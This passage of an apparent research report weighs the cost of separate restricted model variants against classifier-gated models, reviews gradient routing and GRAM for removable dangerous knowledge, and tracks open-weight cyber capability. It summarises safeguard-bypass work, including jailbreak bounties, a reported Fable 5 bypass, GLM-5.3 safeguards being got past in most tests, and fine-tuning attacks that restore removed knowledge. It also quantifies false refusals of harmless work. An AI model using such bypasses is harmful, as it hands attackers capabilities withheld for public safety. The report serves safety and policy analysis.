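This penalty shrinks as more people use the variant. If the tier grew to 2% of traffic, it would keep all 20 copies busy and the penalty would largely disappear. Dividing the same users among many variants increases the penalty. Fifteen restricted variants with 20 copies each would need 300 copies and cost about $336 million a year. The company could keep fewer copies and load a variant only when someone asks for it, but a security team dealing with a break-in might not want to wait for it to load.

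Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could reduce the cost by letting many branches share one copy of the base model. It leaves the base unchanged and stores what each branch learns in a small set of extra weights. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with the 800-million-parameter model, branches made this way matched separately filtered models fairly closely. They caution that the extra weights may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a subject in pretraining.

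### Testing and updating every variant

A company has to test the safety of each variant separately, because the results for one may not apply to the others. For the public variant, it has to check that the restricted knowledge is missing and that users can't easily restore it. For a restricted variant, it has to check how dangerous the added knowledge is and whether the model stays within its instructions. A variant that combines virology with cybersecurity needs its own tests too, because someone might use the two together to do something that neither makes possible alone.

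These tests take a lot of skilled work. When Anthropic tested one recent set of classifiers, people spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past them. An earlier test involved 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a whole subject. Repeating this work for 16 variants would be slow even if the company could afford it.

Every later improvement may also have to be repeated for each variant. An engineer can correct a shared classifier once for all customers, but fixing unwanted behavior in the model itself may require further training of every variant. Users in the restricted tier could have an older model while they wait for their update. Even a lightly modified variant can be released later than the main model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber about two weeks after GPT-5.5.

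### What one gated model costs

A company with a gated model avoids these costs but has to run classifiers on everyone's traffic. The best published figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and forbid, has a language model generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the early version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own refusals. But it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

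In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing cost by checking most traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model has already done nearly all the calculations that the probe needs, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a more capable classifier, which read the prompt and the answer together. They compared four designs:

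| Design | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (the older design) | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

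The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost. The new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model itself, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The security figures are less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses, only one in the final design and two in the single-classifier design.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. The new design's rate is about a third lower than that.

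Even a 0.05% rate of false blocks can be annoying in long sessions. If each exchange independently had that chance of being blocked, a session with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one false block. A coding agent can easily make that many requests on a single task.

These classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity is harder to separate from ordinary work, and Fable 5's broader safeguards interfered more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks. Developers using the API received a refusal when a request was flagged, unless they had set up the fallback themselves. Benchmarks contain more difficult technical questions than everyday traffic does, so the rate for a typical customer is probably lower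 than 8%.

Classifiers also take time and repeated adjustment to tune, according to Anthropic. When the company brought Fable 5 back after the export controls, it added a new classifier that more often blocked harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

That work takes people away from other projects. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Gating accounts for only some of this work, since a company with separate variants would also have to monitor its models and protect their weights.

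The largest cost may come from delaying releases when safeguards aren't ready. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling such delays costly, but he gave no figure. This release pause is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which was mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

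If a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week, one week's delay would cost more than training a branch and running its small fleet for a year. A public variant without the dangerous knowledge might not have to wait for the classifiers. That would probably help with virology but not with cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose

None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's restricted models is known to have had its own pretraining run. OpenAI made its cybersecurity variants by fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining. But its public models contain much of the same knowledge, so it has to pay for safeguards on them as well.

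Anthropic went further towards a single model, since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. This lets Anthropic spread the cost of training over both products and potentially serve them from the same copies of the model.

Consistent with this arrangement, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when they came out in June, as Seetharaman and Kachwala reported in *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Vetted customers paid no more per token for the less restricted version. By the end of the year, Anthropic was charging 20% less for Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40, and twice those prices for a faster mode.

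These prices are weak evidence of costs. A company can lower its prices because the model has become cheaper to run, because competitors have lowered theirs, or because it wants more defenders to use the model. It can also charge the same for two products that cost different amounts to provide. In the example above, giving the restricted tier its own variant would increase the fleet by only 1.5%, from 1,000 copies to 1,015. The company could spread that cost over all its customers without outsiders noticing.

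Company-wide figures aren't enough to answer this question either. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. On average, customers paid about 1.7 times the cost of the computing they used, but the margin on any one model could be very different.

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the price per token alone doesn't determine what a task costs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites a comparison in which the average task cost $2.75 with Fable 5, $2.03 with Opus 5 and $1.54 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A wrongly blocked request can add to the cost if the customer has to rephrase it or start again with another model.

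### When a separate variant pays for itself

A separate variant is worth having if the savings and the harm it prevents are greater than its extra costs. Over a year, the condition is:

*T* + *S* + *E* + *L* < *G* + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H*

- *T* is the cost of training the variant, *S* the extra cost of serving it, and *E* the cost of testing and updating it.
- *L* is the value lost if the public model becomes worse at harmless work.
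- *G* is the saving on classifiers, false blocks, repairs and delayed releases.
- *H* is the damage from one serious misuse. The yearly chance of such a misuse is *p*₁ with a gated model and *p*₂ with separate variants.

In the running example, the variant costs $10 million to train and an extra $17 million a year to serve. If testing and updates cost $13 million, the company saves $10 million on safeguards, and the public model is no worse at harmless work, the variant has to prevent $30 million of expected damage a year to break even. If one serious misuse would do $10 billion of damage, that means lowering the yearly chance of such a misuse by 0.3 percentage points.

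If the model stays in service for a year, pretraining the variant separately for $1 billion raises the required reduction to 10.2 percentage points. That reduction is possible only if the gated model has more than a 10% chance of causing such a disaster each year, and the company probably shouldn't release a model that dangerous at all. A cheaper training method could change this result. Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving from training five profiles in one run.

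*L* can be larger than any of the engineering costs. Suppose the company earns $10 billion a year from the model and loses 1% of that because the public variant is worse at programming. That loss adds $100 million to the cost of a branch and raises the required reduction from 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Removing dangerous virology would probably lose the company much less business than removing hacking skill, so a separate variant is more likely to be worthwhile for biology.

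Cheaper classifiers have weakened the financial case for variants. The example fleet costs about $1.12 billion a year to run. The 2025 classifiers would have added about $266 million a year, so a variant that made them unnecessary would have paid for itself several times over even if it prevented no harm. The newer classifiers would add about $11 million. A variant would actually save less than either amount, because a public model without virology still needs classifiers for other dangerous subjects.

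Nobody has good estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The difference between them is small if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, or if the public variant can retrieve the missing knowledge online. It is larger if thieves are likely to steal the weights. Every copy of a gated model contains the restricted knowledge, so the company in the example has to protect all 1,000 copies. With a separate variant, only 20 copies contain it, and the company could keep those in its most secure data centres.

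The company's calculation will also differ from society's, because most of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the $10 billion, the branch would have to lower the yearly chance of misuse by 3 percentage points to make financial sense. The company might therefore keep a gated model even when a separate variant would be better for everyone else.

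## Can one training run serve several tiers?

A cheaper way to make variants would change the company's calculation, especially for biology. Several research groups are trying to train a single model that keeps its knowledge of each restricted subject in a separate set of weights. A company could then remove those weights for the public and keep them for approved users.

### Gradient routing

Ordinary training spreads knowledge throughout a model. The model predicts the next token in a document, and the training program uses the gradient to calculate how to change each weight to improve the prediction. Training on a virology paper changes nearly every weight slightly, so nobody can later find the virology knowledge and remove it.

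Gradient routing blocks some of the changes to a model's weights, depending on what the document is about. For a virology paper, the training program might discard the changes to all but a small group of weights. That group then learns most of the virology, and the developer can set it to zero after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on language models with up to 700 million parameters. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories, steered what it learned about forests and trees into extra neurons (the units that make up each layer), and then deleted those neurons.

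The chosen weights also learned related material that nobody had labelled. In another test, Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into one number in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. The researchers call this effect absorption. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as it would from any other document, but with gradient routing, the weights that already specialise in virology may absorb much of what the paper teaches. When Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did.

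### Training on mislabelled data

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few weights in every layer for the restricted subject and treats three groups of documents differently:

- Documents labelled as restricted change only the reserved weights.
- For some documents labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
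- All other documents train the whole model in the normal way.

To test how the method handles missing labels, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish. Spanish stood in for a dangerous subject, and in one run they deliberately left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it.

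Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a "leakage" of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was also lower in larger models, though the largest was still tiny.

In a second test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the labelling mistakes came from a real classifier. At any given level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Restoring the biology took an attacker 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for the more strictly filtered model, compared with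 50 steps after the unlearning method RMU.

The method needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. That is far less than a second pretraining run would need, and the single run produces two versions of the model, one with biology and one without. A company with four restricted subjects would need a more flexible method.

### How GRAM works

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues published a method that handles several subjects at once, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a standard language model includes a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), where much of the model's factual knowledge seems to be stored. GRAM keeps one large core MLP in each layer and adds a much smaller module for each restricted subject. The output of the block is

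*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the information entering the block, *E*₁ is the core MLP, and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0, and *m*₁ is always 1. For a vaccine laboratory, the developer would set the virology module's switch to 1 and the other modules' switches to 0, so each layer would add the virology module's output to the core's. Only the developer can change the switches, so a user can't change them by typing a prompt.

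The model trains on one batch of text at a time. A core batch contains general text and updates the core MLP and the rest of the shared weights. With probability *p*cr, the training program also switches on one randomly chosen module and trains it on the same text. Without this step, the model would get worse at ordinary tasks whenever someone switched a module on.

An auxiliary batch contains text on one restricted subject. The model predicts the text using both its shared weights and the subject's module. The module always learns from the batch, while the shared weights learn from it with probability *p*as. Setting *p*as to 0 isolates the subject most strongly, and setting it to 1 lets the shared weights learn from every batch. Another setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often the program draws text on each restricted subject.

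Roland and colleagues set *p*as to 0.3 in their first experiment and 0.5 in their main one, so in the main experiment the shared weights learned from about half of the auxiliary batches. Deleting the virology module therefore doesn't produce a model that never learned from virology papers, and researchers have to test how much virology knowledge is left. Anthropic's summary of the research simplifies this step by describing the general weights as "temporarily frozen" while the model learns from virology text, so that only the virology module changes.

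### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how much is left with a score called the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how well it predicts each kind of text as training goes on. They then find the point at which the baseline was as good as the model they are testing:

compute ratio = baseline training needed to reach the same score ÷ baseline's full training

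Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module removed predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. A model that predicts those papers better than the finished baseline has a ratio above 1.

A good public version would score close to 1 on general text and much lower on restricted subjects. It wouldn't score 0, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and general science, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology. The most useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, which shows how low the score goes when the model never sees the subject.

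The core score measures the model on general text, the retain score on restricted subjects left switched on, and the forget score on those switched off. The elicited score measures the model on the switched-off subjects again after an attacker has fine-tuned it on a sample of text about them.

Roland and colleagues let the shared weights learn some restricted material because this improves the model. In tests on children's stories, raising *p*as from 0 to 1 improved the core score from 0.90 to 0.97 and the retain score from 0.88 to 1.04. But the forget score also rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and the elicited score rose from 0.78 to 0.97, which means almost no restriction remained. A developer has to decide how much model quality to give up to isolate the restricted subject better.

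### From children's stories to virology

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. They compared GRAM with filtering and with two alternatives that take less compute. In the first, they trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each topic using LoRA, which adds small sets of extra weights. In the second, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, they trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topic.

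| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering on every score, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 looks small because children's stories have a lot in common whatever they are about. The difference is easier to see in the stories the models wrote. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel woke before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

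The method also worked with more topics. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from four to 20, the core score stayed at around 0.88 and the retain score at around 0.9. The forget score was between 0.65 and 0.74.

The second experiment was closer to what an AI company would need. A model with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software.

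GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both before and after the fine-tuning attack. With the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Switching any module on or off barely changed general performance. In a smaller run with 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.99 on general text, 1.11 on retained subjects and 0.69 on removed ones.

The saving is fivefold because a single run produces five capability profiles with the same computing budget as the baseline, while filtering needed a run for each. The four modules together add about 200 million parameters, so the model takes more space to store, but each layer uses only the modules that are switched on.

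Filtering would need 16 training runs to cover all 16 combinations of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with all four modules on, although it had never been trained that way, and it scored as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. They reported results only for no modules, each module alone, and all four together, so a company would still have to test the other ten combinations, including virology with cybersecurity.

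### Missing labels

A company using GRAM still has to label its training data, because the labels determine which documents go to which module. Roland and colleagues therefore tested the methods with half of the labels missing, using models with 400 million parameters. They treated the unlabelled text as general text when using filtering or adapters, and trained GRAM on it with all the modules switched on.

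Filtering and adapters both had a forget score of 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. This is probably due to absorption, in which the module that had become good at virology from labelled papers also learned the most from the unlabelled ones. GRAM's core score was slightly lower than theirs, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

This is probably GRAM's most useful advantage, since no company can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But in this test, whether a label was missing did not depend on the document's content. A real classifier tends to miss documents unlike its training examples, such as a chemistry forum post describing a dangerous method. A module trained on ordinary virology papers might absorb those less well. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its labels included a real classifier's mistakes.

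### Larger models

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The forget score fell as the models grew, so deleting a module removed more of the baseline's progress from a large model than from a small one. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which help with every subject, while larger models also learn more that is specific to a subject such as nuclear physics and can't be learned from general text.

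However, compute ratios compare each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A company worried about bioweapons cares about that absolute ability. A public version could fall further behind the full model with each generation and still become more dangerous.

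The elicited score also improved with size, but the attack was relatively weaker on larger models. Roland and colleagues always fine-tuned on 512 passages, or about half a million tokens. That was about 22% as much text as the smallest model had seen on each restricted subject, but only 0.2% as much for the largest. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many, to attack filtered models. Someone who stole the weights of a leading model could probably run a larger attack than the one in the GRAM experiments.

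The result at 5 billion parameters is less reliable than the others. Roland and colleagues trained each of the two largest sizes only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance at those sizes. GRAM's retain score at 5 billion also jumped well above the trend, which they traced to a change in how they trained the model.

The largest test, at 5 billion parameters, differed from the smaller ones in training method as well as size. In the smaller runs, the program combined several batches of the same type before each update to the weights. This weakened what the modules learned, so Roland and colleagues made up for it by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they mixed different types of batch in each update, which fixed the original problem, but they kept the extra restricted text, so the modules learned more than intended.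 A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, since mixing the batches raised the retain score from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the forget score.

### Are adapters good enough?

In the main experiment, low-rank adapters matched GRAM without using more compute. The base model learns only from filtered data, so removing an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on data labelled as restricted. This is true of GRAM only if *p*as is 0. Adapters are also a standard tool, whereas Roland and colleagues acknowledge that building GRAM into a leading company's training would take significant effort.

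Adapters fell behind when Roland and colleagues used several at once, and performance got worse on every subject when all four were switched on. That would matter to a biosecurity team that needs both virology and specialised code, although the company could train a separate adapter for that combination. Adapters also did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

The experiment may have favoured adapters, because their limited capacity matters less when there is little to learn. Each subject had only 40 million tokens of text, and the model saw each document once. However, Roland and colleagues found that, at 100 million parameters, modules built like adapters performed much like ordinary GRAM modules when trained with the GRAM method. The timing and routing of the training mattered more than the shape of the extra weights.

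Adapters therefore look like the easier choice for a company with accurate labels and a few restricted subjects. GRAM is more attractive if the labels are poor or customers need many combinations.

### What GRAM would need to become a product

All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has yet asked a GRAM model to plan an experiment or find a software flaw. Models that predict text better usually perform tasks better, but a model might become slightly worse at prediction and still keep a dangerous ability.

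This gap is widest for cybersecurity. The restricted text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the general text included 2.4 billion tokens of code. Deleting the cybersecurity module makes the model worse at predicting those papers, but it may do little to stop a model trained on that much code from finding software flaws.

Roland and colleagues also tested their models straight after pretraining. A company would then train such a model to follow instructions and use tools, which could strengthen the separation or spread restricted knowledge back into the shared weights. Some evidence suggests that gradient routing can work at this later stage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it in reinforcement learning on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but to remove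 cheating on tasks, not knowledge.

Even if the separation survives, the company has to decide where to keep the modules. Putting them on every server avoids the cost of a separate fleet, and a jailbreak couldn't switch on the virology module. But a thief who copied the weights would get that module, and a software mistake could turn it on for the wrong customer. Keeping the modules only on the most secure servers would bring back the cost of separate copies.

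Wybitul had earlier proposed a more direct link between modules and credential checks. The model would learn when to switch on its virology module, and switching it on would trigger a check of the user's credentials, so the module would serve as a classifier as well as a store of knowledge. Wybitul didn't test the idea, and it would give up part of GRAM's protection, because a user might find a wording that gets virology out of the model without switching on the module.

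A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, a problem GRAM shares with filtering. One reply was that feeding in millions of tokens would at least cost the attacker more, and that the developer of a closed model could watch for prompts full of virology. The developer can't do this once someone else has the weights and can run the model privately.

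Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and is "not sure it ever will be" used in one.

### Removing one article at a time

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a related method at about the same time. Their main goal was to let a developer remove a particular source, such as a newspaper article, after a legal request. Each layer has shared neurons that learn from every source and a pool of "sink" neurons. Every source gets its own random selection from the pool, and the model uses that selection only when it processes that source.

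Unlike GRAM, the method never stops the shared neurons from learning. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from other articles tend to overwrite it in the shared neurons. The article's sink neurons face much less interference, so they learn the fact first, and training then does little to keep it in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and assigned each article its own set of 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's neurons removed most of the facts found only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general tests, the model with sink neurons averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model averaged 55.5%.

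They also treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With the neurons for those books turned off, the model learned from fine-tuning on part of the text no faster than a model that had never seen the books. An unlearning method failed within ten steps of the same fine-tuning.

Preserving facts that appear in several sources suits copyright requests but not dangerous subjects. If 20 papers describe how to make a virus more transmissible, removing one of them would probably leave the method in the model. A company would have to group all 20 into one source before training, which brings back the labelling problem. The Harry Potter test shows that such groups can work, but the content of those books overlaps with other knowledge much less than virology does. Ghosal and colleagues also left instruction training for later work.

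### Later tests and finished models

Nobody appears to have repeated the GRAM experiments independently. The closest thing to a replication is *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, in which Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, varying the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking from none to all. The more they used it, the more clearly the models separated biology from other subjects. Ordinary unlearning then did less damage to the rest of the model, about a quarter as much for two of the three unlearning methods they tried. They didn't delete the reserved weights, so they didn't test removal itself. Wybitul also helped develop the original gradient routing method.

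Another practical drawback of GRAM is that a company must choose its restricted subjects before pretraining begins. REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), instead starts with a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide the MLP in each layer into many small "experts" and use a learned router to send each token to a few of them.

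REX first finds the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text. It copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts. The router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. The developer can then remove the copies to make a public version. A light round of RMU suppresses some of the dangerous knowledge that remains in the other weights.

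Jin and colleagues tested REX on much larger models than GRAM's and used multiple-choice questions instead of text prediction. One of these models, the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and originally answered 83.2% of questions about dangerous biology correctly. The version without the copied experts scored 32.4%, while guessing would score about 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test changed by less than three percentage points.

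After further ordinary training on 250 million tokens, the REX model's score on dangerous biology rose to 42.8%. A model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to its score before RMU. This is the best evidence so far that removable knowledge can stay separate during the training that follows pretraining. But in REX, the developer removes the copied experts only after this training, so they can absorb dangerous knowledge during it. Someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it on virology papers would be training a model without those experts, which is a harder test of whether the knowledge is gone.

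## How long does a restriction last?

Restricting access matters only while attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, however cleanly a company separates dangerous knowledge within its own model. The main alternative is an open-weight model, and in cybersecurity these have recently caught up with restricted models in about four to seven months.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a capability is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with other models and ordinary tools. Suppose a restricted model would give an attacker a 10% chance of breaking into a company. Lifting the restriction adds one percentage point if the best freely available model already gives a 9% chance, but nine points if that model gives only 1%. A developer therefore can't work out marginal risk by testing only its own model.

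A restriction prevents less harm as free models improve, but it keeps turning away legitimate users at the same rate.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, and on simulated networks where the model had to carry out a whole attack. The table also includes a December result from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

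| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | Newer, better defended networks | About 5 months |

The last row is the most relevant to access tiers. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

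By then the leading closed models had improved again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network of the AI Security Institute (AISI). A week earlier, AISI had described Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved, as its hardest network. Companies can therefore keep a lead by restricting each new model, even though each restriction soon loses much of its value.

GLM-5.2's two results show that the length of the lag depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index and found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, questions the evidence behind the widely cited lag of a few months and notes that open-weight models remained weakest at the deepest reasoning about exploits.

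### When a model is good at everything except the dangerous part

A model can be close to the leaders on general benchmarks and still lack a particular dangerous skill. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, is an example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that UK AISI ran in July with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models got credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

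Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, a complete exploit, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its overall score could wrongly suggest that it was about a third of the way to being dangerous.

Averages can also make a model look safer than it is. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker could keep trying.

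The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weak exploit results to allegations that Moonshot had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation could explain the weak results, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples of them to train on. If so, safeguards on closed models may make distilled models lag longer in the skills those safeguards restrict.

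That gap didn't last long. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was strong at building complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity.

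Public evidence about biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Kimi K3's results suggest that a model this close on those tasks may be further behind on the most dangerous biology.

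### Did Fable 5 add any risk?

People argued over marginal risk in June 2026, after a US export control directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. Researchers at Amazon had reported getting past some of its safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of their work and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

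Stamos also led an open letter in which dozens of security experts wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they said GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.7 and other models could reproduce the reported results. Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, had read research on the bypass. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code with known flaws, and it refused at first. After several manual steps, they got it to write scripts that tested whether a patch worked, which Moussouris considered ordinary defensive work.

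This is a strong argument that the reported bypass did little harm, but it doesn't show that the model behind the safeguards was harmless. Anthropic most wanted to withhold the ability to build exploits. A month later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 couldn't build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. A bypass that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would therefore probably have given attackers something they couldn't yet get from a model they could download. GPT-5.5 was a closer match to Fable 5, but its public version had safeguards too.

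According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories also complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". The more the loss of Fable 5 hurt defenders, the harder it is to argue that the model offered attackers nothing new.

Judging each model against the others has a further problem. If five companies release the same capability in the same month, each can truthfully claim that its release added almost nothing, although together they made the capability widely available.

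Stamos's comparison with Chinese models has become more persuasive since June. Now that people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a bypass that gave them the abilities of Mythos 5 would add much less risk.

### Falling prices

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, by about 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later.

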